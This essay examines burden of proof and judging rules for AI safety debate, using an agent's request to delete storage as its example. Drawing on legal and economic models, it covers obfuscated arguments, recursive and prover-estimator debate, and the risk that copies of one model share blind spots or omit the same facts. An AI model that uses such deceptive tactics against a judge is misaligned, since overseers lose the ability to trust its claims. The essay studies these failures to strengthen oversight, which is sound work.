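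Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that even the civil standard is really a ratio between probabilities rather than a threshold of 0.5. Such a comparison suits a symmetric AI debate, where the judge only has to pick the better of two answers, but it is the wrong test for a deletion. Suppose the agent's explanation of where the storage came from is 40% likely, the critic's is 20% likely, and explanations that neither offered account for the remaining 40%. The agent's explanation is twice as likely as the critic's but still far below 90%.

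The threshold applies to the judge's belief after the debate, which depends partly on what the judge had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose four out of five earlier proposals like this one were sound. The prior odds are 4 to 1, and the threshold probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this debate would be if the proposal were sound than if it were unsound. The likelihood ratio must therefore be at least $9/4 = 2.25$ for the judge's belief to reach the threshold.

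The likelihood ratio depends on the judge's record with such debates, not on how convincing the agent seems in this one. If the agent convinces the judge in 90% of debates about sound proposals and 40% of debates about unsound ones, convincing the judge gives a ratio of 2.25. If the second figure were 50%, the ratio would be 1.8, and the judge should refuse the proposal even when convinced.

The same calculation gives the verdict when the judge cannot decide. If the debate would have looked the same whether or not the proposal was sound, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's probability stays at the prior of 80%. The agent loses because that is below the 90% needed for approval. But if nineteen out of twenty earlier requests had been sound, the prior would be 95%, and an uninformative debate should end in approval. Policy debate has a fixed rule that the negative wins such cases. An approver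 can do better with a record of past requests and a rough idea of how much harm each kind of mistake would do, although both the prior and the harms may be hard to estimate for a new kind of action.

### Counting the same doubt twice

A high threshold and a sceptical prior both make approval harder. The threshold of 0.9 reflects how bad a mistaken deletion would be, while the prior reflects how often requests like this one are unsound. Requests to delete live records might almost always be sound and still need a threshold of 0.99, because the rare mistake would be ruinous. Requests to rename a draft document might need hardly any scrutiny, even if half of them were wrong.

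Kaplow's analysis of permits treats these considerations separately and counts each one once: how common harmful applications are, how well the evidence distinguishes them from harmless ones, and how much good or harm would follow.

An approver can easily count the danger of an action twice. Suppose they reason that deletions are dangerous, so this one should start at even odds, and then also insist on being 90% sure. The evidence from the debate now needs a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 2.25. Since the true prior odds that the request is sound are 4 to 1, a request that just passes has odds of 36 to 1, or about 97%. The approver is therefore rejecting requests that are 95% likely to be sound, which would make sense only if a false approval were at least 19 times as bad as a false rejection.

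The same thing can happen with an AI judge if its instructions tell it to be suspicious of the agent and the designer also requires a high score for approval. It would be safer to ask the judge for its plain probability estimate and apply the threshold afterwards. More dangerous requests may also be unsound more often, which would justify a lower prior, but that prior should be based on the record of past requests, not the size of the possible loss.

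### Who can produce the evidence cheaply

Economists of litigation approach the burden of production through incentives. Hay and Spier ask which party should have it if the aim is to spend as little as possible on evidence. Their argument has three main premises:

- Both parties have access to the evidence and know what it shows, but the court doesn't.
- The court sees either all of the evidence or none of it.
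- Presenting the evidence costs little enough that a party will do so whenever it needs to in order to win.

Under these premises, the party with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favourable, and the other party never presents any. The court reaches the right decision whoever has the burden, so only the expense differs. In the database case, the agent should have the burden if

$$P(\text{sound}) \times \text{agent's cost} \;<\; P(\text{unsound}) \times \text{critic's cost}.$$

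Who should have the burden of proof depends on how often each side is right as well as how easily each can produce evidence, though people often mention only the evidence. Suppose the agent needs 1 unit of effort to prove that a safe deletion is safe, and the critic needs 3 to prove that an unsafe one is unsafe. If 80% of requests are safe, giving the agent the burden takes 0.8 units of effort per request on average, and giving it to the critic takes 0.6. The critic should therefore have the burden, even though each of its proofs takes three times as much effort, because it would need to produce one for only 20% of requests.

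This conclusion is fragile because it assumes that the critic never misses anything. Suppose the critic overlooks the evidence in one unsafe case out of ten, and each resulting data loss counts as 90 units. If the critic has the burden of proof, the total is then 0.54 units for evidence plus 1.8 for lost data. If the agent has the burden, the total is still 0.8 units, provided the agent can always prove that a safe deletion is safe.

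Hay and Spier find that courts roughly follow their rule. Plaintiffs usually have the burden, which makes sense if most people obey the law. Courts shift it to the defendant when the circumstances point strongly to wrongdoing, as when a surgeon leaves an implement inside a patient, or when the defendant can prove the point much more easily. For example, a borrower who claims to have repaid a debt must prove it, since they can produce a receipt. An agent that claims to have checked what the storage contains is in a similar position, because it can show the output of the check.

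A common reason for putting the burden of proof on the plaintiff is that whoever disturbs the status quo should have to justify doing so. Hay, in *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, replies that the defendant could usually have prevented the lawsuit by giving the plaintiff what they asked for. He also argues for putting the burden on the defendant. If plaintiffs know whether their claims are good, and every claim goes to court, nobody will bring a bad claim, because it would lose and waste money. Requiring proof of good claims would then be pointless. This argument fails if plaintiffs can be mistaken about their claims, or if they can bring bad claims in the hope of a settlement. An AI agent can be mistaken about its request, so Hay's argument for putting the burden on the other side doesn't apply to the database case.

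In other models, one party may have evidence that the other lacks. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, consider an injured person who can usually present only limited evidence. If everyone expects the court to accept that evidence when it stands alone, a defendant who took care will present more, but if everyone expects the court to find it insufficient, the defendant has no reason to respond. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and a burden of proof rule can guide the parties and the court to the better one. They also find that a more active judge can achieve the same result by announcing, partway through, who will win if nobody presents more evidence. An approver could easily do this in an AI debate.

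*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two interested parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties works better even if a lone arbitrator would be as well informed, on average, as they are. This is because an arbitrator who hears them can assign the burden of proof so as to learn as much as possible from a contest that looks inconclusive. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) works out how the arbitrator's rule should change as the parties' information changes. This suggests that the best burden of proof for an agent may depend on whether it has inspected the storage or only read its label.

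Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way to influence what people do before any dispute, and reaches a very different conclusion. He finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden on the *other* party gives the strongest incentive. For AI debate, this matters much more in training than when an approver is deciding about one deletion.

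### Good requests that a heavy burden discourages

When courts impose liability on weak evidence, they deter some harmful acts but can also discourage harmless or beneficial ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. Doctors may avoid high-risk patients, for instance. Kaplow's argument assumes that people anticipate how a court will rule and adjust what they do.

An approval system works somewhat differently, because its immediate effect is to allow or block a particular request. But Kaplow points out that the prospect of refusal can also influence what people do before they make a request. If regulators often block mergers, firms will put less effort into finding merger partners, even for harmless mergers. An agent trained under a heavy burden of proof might similarly stop proposing deletions, even where deletion is the right repair. A designer who counts only rejected requests will miss this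 effect, because there is no record of requests the agent never makes.

The burden can also change the prior. Suppose a 0.9 threshold leads the agent to drop its weakest requests, so that nine out of ten of the remaining ones are sound. The prior odds are now 9 to 1, and the judge can approve a request even if the debate adds no evidence. A judge who still assumes 4 to 1 will refuse too often. Kaplow describes how a stricter standard of proof in lawsuits could even increase the number of mistaken findings of liability, because people who feel safer would do more harmless things that look suspicious, and more of these cases would reach the courts.

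### When both debaters are copies of one model

Hay and Spier assume that both sides know the evidence. This is fairly realistic if the agent and the critic are copies of one model, which start with the same abilities and general knowledge, and both can inspect the same files. If the critic sees only the agent's summary, the assumption fails, and the agent should have to produce the evidence because only the agent has it.

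Even if the agent and the critic have identical abilities, one may need to do more work to prove its case. Showing that a deletion is unsafe may take one log entry, while showing that it is safe may mean checking every service that could use the storage. But the agent has already been working in the system, and a critic that starts as a fresh copy would have to repeat some of that work. If these differences cancelled out, Hay and Spier's rule would depend only on how often requests are sound, and with prior odds of 4 to 1 that a request is sound, it would put the burden on the critic.

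That would be unwise for a destructive action, because copies of the same model can make the same mistakes. If the agent misreads a label because the model tends to misread such labels, the critic may misread it too, and both will believe the deletion is safe. Hay and Spier assume that the parties know what the evidence shows, so their analysis doesn't cover this mistake. It would be better for the agent to first produce some basic evidence, such as the provider's record of what the storage belongs to. In Demougin and Fluet's model, the plaintiff must always do at least this much. The critic would then have to produce specific objections, and the agent would keep the burden of persuasion.

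Hay and Spier assume that the court sees all of the evidence or none, which doesn't fit a debate in which models choose what to quote. They suppose that if one party presents the evidence selectively, the other will supply the rest. A second copy of the model with full access to the evidence could do that, if the format gives it enough space. Demougin and Fluet also assume that nobody can fabricate evidence. A language model can invent a log entry, so the judge needs quotations and tool outputs that software has checked. Irving and colleagues also require checks on whatever the debaters reveal, and note that two agents can't usefully debate a coin toss if nobody shows the coin.

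Kaplow assumes that people adjust their behavior to the verdicts they expect. For AI models, this holds mainly during training, although a trained model may still react to an earlier refusal in the same session.

### A verdict of "not settled"

The judge could also be allowed to declare the question unsettled. This can be the most accurate verdict on a factual question, but when the debate is about an action, somebody still has to decide what happens next, because the storage will be either deleted or kept in the meantime. The third verdict is therefore useful only if it leads to something other than a plain refusal, such as having an engineer inspect the storage.

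Suppose an inspection by the engineer would settle the question at a loss of 0.5, on the same scale as the 9 for a false approval and the 1 for a false rejection. The judge should then approve only when more than about 94% confident that approval is right, refuse only when less than 50% confident, and order the inspection in between, where approving and refusing both have an expected loss above 0.5. If an uninformative debate leaves the judge at 80%, refusing has an expected loss of 0.8 and approving 1.8, so the inspection has the lowest loss. If the inspection's loss were more than 0.9, it would never be worth ordering, and the judge would return to the single threshold.

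A debater that is about to lose could seek this verdict by pleading that nobody can know the answer. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward an agent for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could defeat this plea by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. If the agent in the database case said that it couldn't determine who owns the storage, it would have to show which checks it had tried, and the critic could defeat the plea by naming another check that would give the answer.

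Irving and colleagues describe a version for board games. Two agents debate who wins from a given position, but the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice pleads that the game will take too long to resolve, so they play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable; otherwise, Alice has justified her plea. Alice couldn't justify it just by showing that a very long game is possible, because mathematicians have constructed Go games of more than $10^{47}$ moves, while professional games very rarely last more than 400.

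The judge can be too generous or too strict with pleas of ignorance. If arguing that nothing is certain becomes the best strategy, debate is useless, but a designer would notice how often agents pleaded ignorance. Irving and colleagues warn that the opposite failure is harder to detect. An agent may give a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent may be unable to win by pointing that out. Experimenters could look for this by including requests that the available files can't settle and counting how often either debater says so.

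## What an unanswered argument proves

Suppose the critic in the database case points out that nobody has confirmed which system the storage belongs to, and the agent's reply doesn't address this. Under the burden of rejoinder, a policy debate judge would treat the point as granted. Whether the approver should do the same depends on why the agent didn't answer. It may have had no answer, but it may also have run out of space or missed the point.

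### Why policy debaters have to answer everything

The *General Debate Judge Guide* instructs tournament judges to treat a dropped or poorly answered argument as valid, even if they personally disagree with it.

Jacobs derives the rule from ordinary conversation, where people generally assume that a listener who doesn't object to a claim accepts it. If silence means consent, debaters who disagree have a duty to say so. Coaches also had a practical reason to enforce this duty. Teams in early college debates often delivered prepared speeches that never addressed the other side's arguments. Jacobs quotes a 1944 complaint that compares such debates to parallel lines that "meet only at infinity." Losing every point they ignored gave teams a reason to respond to each other.

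The rule also limits how far a judge's own opinions affect the result. According to Jacobs, judges of the first intercollegiate debates were told to decide "without regard to the merits of the question." A judge who supplied an answer that a team had missed would be debating for that team. The rule makes sense in a contest of skill, but the approver wants to know whether the storage is live, and the agent's failure to answer an objection doesn't make the objection true.

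Some debate formats are less strict. According to Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*, judges in the Public Forum format generally grant a dropped argument, though the team that benefits still has to explain why it matters. In World Schools debate, judges don't always grant it. Courts can be cautious too. A judge quoted in *Bryan Garner on Words* says that when one party calls a fact clear from the record and the other doesn't respond, the court will often call the fact "uncontested", but not necessarily "conceded". The approver could use the same distinction. "Uncontested" would mean only that nobody objected, and the approver would still have to decide how much weight to give that.

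### One refutation is enough

In the 2018 game, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments and may ignore the rest. A negative team in policy debate can similarly win on a single stock issue, but each team still loses any point it leaves unanswered.

Irving and colleagues need the one-refutation rule to keep debates short, and they illustrate it by counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can check only whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state how many of these primes are below 500,000, which fixes her count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, so Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single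 number, which the judge checks. If Bob had to challenge every false count, the number of disputes could double at each step.

Bob isn't penalized for saying nothing about the other ranges, but neither debater can abandon the point in dispute. In the holiday debate, Alice answered "Alaska" and Bob countered with "Bali". If Alice then changed her answer to Hawaii, she would lose, because she hadn't refuted Bali. A policy debater in the same position could give up one argument and still win on another.

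Because Bob needs only one flaw, he should attack the weakest point he can find. If that attack fails, the judge has some evidence for the points he didn't attack, since he presumably thought they would be harder to refute. In a policy round, a team with ten arguments to answer in six minutes may leave a bad one unanswered for lack of time, so its silence is much weaker evidence that the argument is true.

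Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find the one-refutation rule unintuitive. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under the rule, Bob should lose, but the judge may be tempted to still believe the convincing point. Irving and colleagues think judges may need explicit instructions about the rule.

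### Cases built from weak evidence

The one-refutation rule suits an argument in which every step has to hold, but many arguments aren't like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has five independent signs that the storage holds test data, such as its label and its small size. Each sign is twice as likely to appear if the storage holds test data as if it holds live data. Starting from even odds, the five signs give odds of 32 to 1, or about 97%. If the critic completely discredits one of them, the other four still give 16 to 1, or about 94%. This is above the 90% approval threshold from the database example, so the agent shouldn't lose.

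If the agent states its confidence in each sign, as Irving and colleagues suggest, the critic can't win just by saying a label is weak evidence. But small overstatements can compound. If each sign is really only 1.5 times as likely under the agent's explanation, the five together give odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88%, which is below the threshold. The critic might manage to prove only that one of the five figures is slightly too high. A judge who rejects the whole case for that will reject many sound cases, while a judge who overlooks it will miss the combined error.

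Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people often have trouble judging probabilistic arguments, and they want experiments before anyone is confident that such debates work.

### How much a critic's silence is worth

When a critic examines an answer and fails to show a flaw, the judge can measure the value of that failure with a likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the critic fails to show a flaw in 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The ratio is

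$$\frac{P(\text{no flaw shown}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{no flaw shown}\mid\text{wrong})}=\frac{0.95}{0.30}\approx 3.2,$$

so the critic's silence favours the answer by about 3.2 to 1. If a weaker critic fails to show a flaw in 90% of wrong answers, the ratio falls to $0.95/0.90\approx 1.06$, and its silence is almost worthless. The table applies both ratios to a judge who starts out 80% confident, as in the database example.

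| Critic | Wrong answers in which it shows no flaw | Judge's confidence if it shows no flaw | Judge's confidence if it shows a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30% | 93% | 22% |
| Weak | 90% | 81% | 67% |

With a threshold of 90%, the judge should approve if the strong critic shows no flaw but refuse if the weak critic shows none, even if the two debates are identical word for word. To reach the threshold, the judge needs a ratio of at least 2.25, so the critic can miss no more than about 42% of wrong answers.

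The critic's behaviour on correct answers matters too. If it persuades the judge that an answer is flawed for 70% of wrong answers and 70% of correct ones, the ratio is 1, and its silence is again no evidence that an answer is correct.

A critic's silence is evidence that a proposal is sound only if the critic would probably have shown a flaw had there been one. The critic needs access to the relevant files and must not share the agent's blind spots, which is a problem when both are copies of one model. It also needs a reason to expose the flaw, a turn to do so, and a way to demonstrate it to a judge who knows less. Even a capable critic may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. A designer could estimate how often a critic misses flaws by planting errors in good proposals, although planted errors may be easier to find than an agent's own.

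Irving and colleagues describe a game that meets these conditions unusually well. Alice and Bob see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is telling the truth. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, provided the players knew how to play. Bob's silence is strong evidence because he can see the whole photograph and can easily and conclusively refute a lie. In the database case, the critic may have to search many services before it can refute anything.

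### Positive proof or lack of refutation

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes two policies for the judge. A cautious judge decides for a side only if it has given positive proof of its claim. A more trusting judge also accepts a claim because the opponent couldn't refute it. The trusting policy makes debate more powerful, but it relies on the debaters being skilled and on the judge knowing how skilled they are. Michael and colleagues regard positive proof as a fallback and hope to move towards the trusting policy as debaters and judges improve.

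The difference matters for a claim such as "no other service uses this storage". The agent can show the result of each check it made, but it can't quote a passage proving that it overlooked nothing. A judge who insists on positive proof might never accept the claim. A trusting judge could accept it if a capable critic failed to name a dependent service, since the critic would win by naming just one. This is the extra power that an opponent provides in the 2018 mathematical analogy.

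The 2023 experiment is some evidence that judges can benefit from seeing that a claim went unrefuted. Human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed fewer quotations because a claim was more reliable if the opponent couldn't refute it. This is only a hypothesis, and dishonest consultants could also have chosen quotations that didn't help the judge.

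The wrong verdicts show how silence can mislead. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed, and in 21% they didn't respond to the other side. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts, and the researchers didn't analyse the correct ones in the same way, so these figures don't give the overall miss rate a judge would need for the likelihood ratio.

In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge ended the debate after the first round, when the debaters had written only their opening statements. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. Otherwise, the judge might count an argument as unrefuted when the debaters had no chance to reply to it.

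They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as a debater. Judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments on a five-point scale, and gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. A judge would therefore have been unwise to infer much from GPT-4's failure to answer an argument. Current models are far more capable, so a designer would have to measure their miss rates separately.

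### When a debater answers with something else

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied what a listener should infer when a debater answers an argument without giving the reply that would matter most. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it declined in Bangkok. In this scenario, each student had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but had time to mention only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%.

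Manila is no more relevant than Cairo to a claim about the world's capitals. Glazer and Rubinstein propose that listeners take any reply other than Manila as an admission that education declined there too. They built a mathematical model to test whether this reasoning could be sensible.

In the model, a listener chooses between two outcomes, one favoured by each debater. Five equally important facts each support one of the outcomes, and the correct outcome is the one that at least three facts support. Both debaters know all five facts, and the listener knows none. Debaters can't lie, and they can reveal only facts that support their own side. The listener has time for just two facts in total. The facts can fall in 32 combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that would lead to the fewest mistakes across them.

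| Format | Fewest mistakes across the 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| One debater reveals two facts | 4 |
| Each debater reveals one fact at the same time | 5 (on average) |
| One debater reveals a fact, then the other replies with one | 3 |

In the best format, the second debater replies to the first. Under one of the best rules for this format, only certain replies defeat each opening fact. If the first debater opens with fact 1, for example, the second can win only by replying with fact 2. If the second debater replies with fact 3 instead, fact 2 must support the first debater, because the second would have used it if it had been available. If all 32 combinations were equally likely at the start, the first debater now has a 75% chance of being right, although a listener who took the debate literally would call it even because each side has revealed one fact. A reply with fact 2 would have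 reduced that chance to 20%.

How strong a reply is therefore depends on the argument it answers, even though all five facts are equally good evidence. Under the same rule, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 defeats the other, so whichever one the first debater opens with wins if the second debater replies with the other.

An approver could use this idea by announcing which reply would settle a point. Suppose the approver says that only the provider's ownership record can answer the claim that the storage is live. If the agent could have looked up that record but cites the label instead, the approver has some reason to suspect that the record is unfavourable. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a similar result from Fishman and Hagerty (1990) for a single speaker who may present one of several equally informative signals. The best rule puts the signals in order, and if the speaker presents a later one,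 the listener treats this as an admission that the earlier ones were unfavourable.

Glazer and Rubinstein also give a version that produces no mistakes. The first debater names three facts as favourable without proving any of them, and the second debater wins by showing that one of them is unfavourable. This is very close to the one-refutation rule. The listener can safely treat the lack of a refutation as proof because the second debater knows every fact, wants to win and can disprove any false claim.

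Glazer and Rubinstein make strong assumptions and don't offer a general theory of debate. AI debaters may be mistaken or lie, and the facts in a real dispute are rarely independent and equally important. Their best rule is also hard to state in ordinary language. A simpler rule for the example of the capitals would require a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. That rule leads to seven mistakes, while a listener who heard only one debater would make four. Judges who apply the idea roughly could therefore do worse than if they hadn't heard a reply.

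### Adding evidence and obscuring it

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a reply always adds information. *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) examines what happens if the second debater can instead obscure what the first has revealed.

In the model, an accuser and a respondent compete for public support. The truth about the accusation is a number between 0 and 1, and each citizen supports the accuser if their estimate of it is above a personal cut-off. The accuser first commits to a way of revealing information about the number. The respondent sees this choice and then commits to a strategy. In one version the respondent can only add information, and in the other the respondent can only blur what the accuser reveals before it reaches citizens.

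If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the public learns the whole truth when the respondent can only add information, and nothing when the respondent can only blur it. Both results hold whatever the public believed beforehand.

This is because, in the first version, either side can reveal everything by itself. If another outcome is better for one side than full revelation, it is worse for the other side, which would then reveal everything. In the second version, either side can keep the public completely uninformed, the accuser by revealing nothing and the respondent by blurring everything. Neither will therefore accept a more informative outcome that leaves it worse off.

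AI debate usually has zero-sum rewards, which is a reason to doubt that competition alone will inform the judge. If a capable critic can only add evidence, its silence suggests that it had nothing useful to add. If it can also make the agent's evidence harder to understand, the agent may start with a good case and end up without a convincing one.

The complete loss of information is probably a worst case for AI debate. Citizens in the blurring version never see the accuser's original message, but an AI debate judge can reread what the agent wrote, so the critic would have to confuse the judge instead of removing the evidence. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also assume that neither side lies and that both choose their strategies before getting any private information about the truth. They expect their main results to hold if the debaters have private information, but they haven't proved it.

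The results also depend on the two sides having opposed interests. In one of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's examples without zero-sum rewards, both sides would rather tell the public only whether the number is above or below one half than reveal it exactly. Similarly, if an agent and a critic both benefited from keeping the approver partly uninformed, they could omit the same facts, and the approver would be wrong to treat the critic's silence as evidence for the agent's claim.

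## Who must find the flaw in a long argument

Even a capable critic may know that the conclusion of a long argument is false but be unable to identify a faulty step. The designer then has to decide whether the critic should lose for that failure or the proposer should have to do more to win.

### Splitting an argument until the judge can check it

Irving and colleagues would use the method from the prime count, which researchers call recursive debate, for any argument too long for the judge to read. Alice states what the first half of the argument establishes, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they keep splitting that half until the judge can check a single step. The argument can also be split into parts other than halves.

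*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input. Bob picks the step that calls an outside library and says the library doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now look up the version without reading the rest of the code.

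Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in 2021 that one debater has a tree of claims in its head, and the other walks down the tree looking for a faulty claim at the end of a branch.

The two debaters have different tasks because of the formula $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ from the 2018 paper, which requires Alice to have one argument $x$ that survives every reply. If her claim is false, every argument she could give has some reply that defeats it:

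$$\forall x\,\exists y\;\neg H(q,x,y).$$

Bob needs to find only one winning reply, but he has to find it after Alice has chosen her argument. A dishonest Alice can therefore pick the argument whose flaw is hardest to find. This problem does not arise in the 2018 theory, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob would find a winning reply whenever one existed.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

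*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the AI debaters and argued about physics problems before judges who knew much less physics. The researchers kept changing the rules to stop dishonest tricks. For example, they added a form of cross-examination to keep debaters from making vague statements and reinterpreting them later. They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater gives a long argument that must be wrong somewhere, but neither debater knows where.

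Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody has published them. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains one. She can do this without knowing where the factors are. Bob can run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of her statements is false. But to identify a false one, he would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and if he could do that round after round, he could factor the number.

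An honest debater would argue that the number is composite by proving that the quick test is reliable. A dishonest opponent can say that this proof also has a mistake somewhere, but that they can't tell where. In both debates, the judge then sees a long argument from one side and a vague doubt from the other. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

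Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than finding a factor. The judge could then give some weight to the opponent's failure to find a mistake. For the physics problems, however, they saw no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. They had drawn less than half of one honest argument, and it already contained around 30 claims. The largest disagreement about any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%.

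They also explain how to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim $F$, Alice picks some statement $A$ that she thinks is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". The first assertion is false if $A$ is false, and the second is false if $A$ is true, so exactly one of them is false, but Alice doesn't know which. She can split each assertion again in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, of which one is false.

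Suppose Bob loses unless he names the false assertion. He has about a 0.1% chance of guessing it, so Alice nearly always wins. If Bob can instead win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, Alice loses, but so does every honest debater with a long argument.

Random checks don't help much either. Suppose that false arguments of this kind have one bad step among their 1,024 and sound ones have none. The judge would have to check 569 steps, and find them all correct, to reach the likelihood ratio of 2.25 that the approver needed in the database example. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive unless it has many flaws.

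One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that an expert may suspect obfuscation because they have solved many similar problems, and that suspicion is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't.

### Making the proposer write out the whole argument

One solution is to give the proposer a much heavier burden of production. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires the proposer, Alice, to write out every step of her reasoning, in steps small enough for a person to judge. Her opponent, Bob, then points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If it is correct, Alice wins.

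Bob still has to locate the flaw, but now he can, because he can see every step and predict how a person would judge it. If the task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about $T\log T$, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, because nobody can find a wrong step in a correct argument. A more elaborate version allows for human judges who don't always give the same answer. Alice states how likely a person is to say yes at each step, Bob disputes one of these probabilities, and the judge tests it by collecting several human answers.

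Policy debate puts a similar burden on the affirmative in its constructive speeches. In the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of her code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The drawback is length, because an AI system may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. If its own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and a person would need 1,000 steps to follow each of those, the full argument has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers letting Alice write out her own 1,000 steps first, and then only the human-readable version of whichever step Bob disputes. That would take about 2,000 steps. But Bob may not know which of the first 1,000 is wrong, so Alice can again win with an obfuscated argument.

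The same post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the prime example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor of the result. If she confidently says no and is wrong, he has caught her claiming knowledge she doesn't have. Bob must be able to make up questions that he can answer and that look just like the ones in the debate, and the post gives examples where he can't. A commenter asked why the fresh copy wouldn't just say "I don't know". According to the reply, that answer would count against Alice only if Bob's questions were about as hard as hers, and nobody knew how to guarantee this.

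### Making the critic state probabilities

The 2026 protocol, prover-estimator debate, still splits a claim into parts. Alice, the prover, does the splitting, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses which part to pursue, a choice Bob made in ordinary recursive debate. Apart from a small opening reward, she can gain only by correctly saying whether one of Bob's probabilities is too high or too low.

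Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely. Two numbers are fixed in advance: the depth $d$, which is how many times the debaters will split a claim, and the stability $\rho$, which measures how much small errors in the parts can affect the whole. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false.
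2. Bob states the probability that it is true. A random draw with this probability comes out "true" or "false", and Alice receives $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into parts whose answers would settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
5. A random draw from these probabilities marks each part true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the claim would then be true. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
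6. Alice picks one part to pursue. Bob's probability for that part is now the one in dispute, and the debaters return to step 3.
7. After the last split, a human judgement of the remaining claim replaces the random draw. Alice has to supply the evidence for this claim without seeing the earlier debate, so she can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

Alice's gains are always Bob's losses. If $k$ counts down from $d$ to 0, her reward in round $k$ is

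$$r_k=\frac{a_k\,(m_k-\hat p_k)}{\rho^{k}},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is Bob's probability, $m_k$ is 1 if the result is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and $a_k$ is $+1$ if Alice said "too low", $-1$ if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round.

Now suppose Alice tries the prime trick with ten intervals, one of which contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be it, so each has a 90% chance of being factor-free. If Alice picks an interval and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 times the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 times the stake one time in ten. On average she gains nothing, and saying "too high" is no better.

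If Bob gave each of the ten intervals an independent 90% chance of containing no factor, all ten would be factor-free about 35% of the time. That would contradict his belief that the number is composite, so he has to give probabilities for combinations of intervals.

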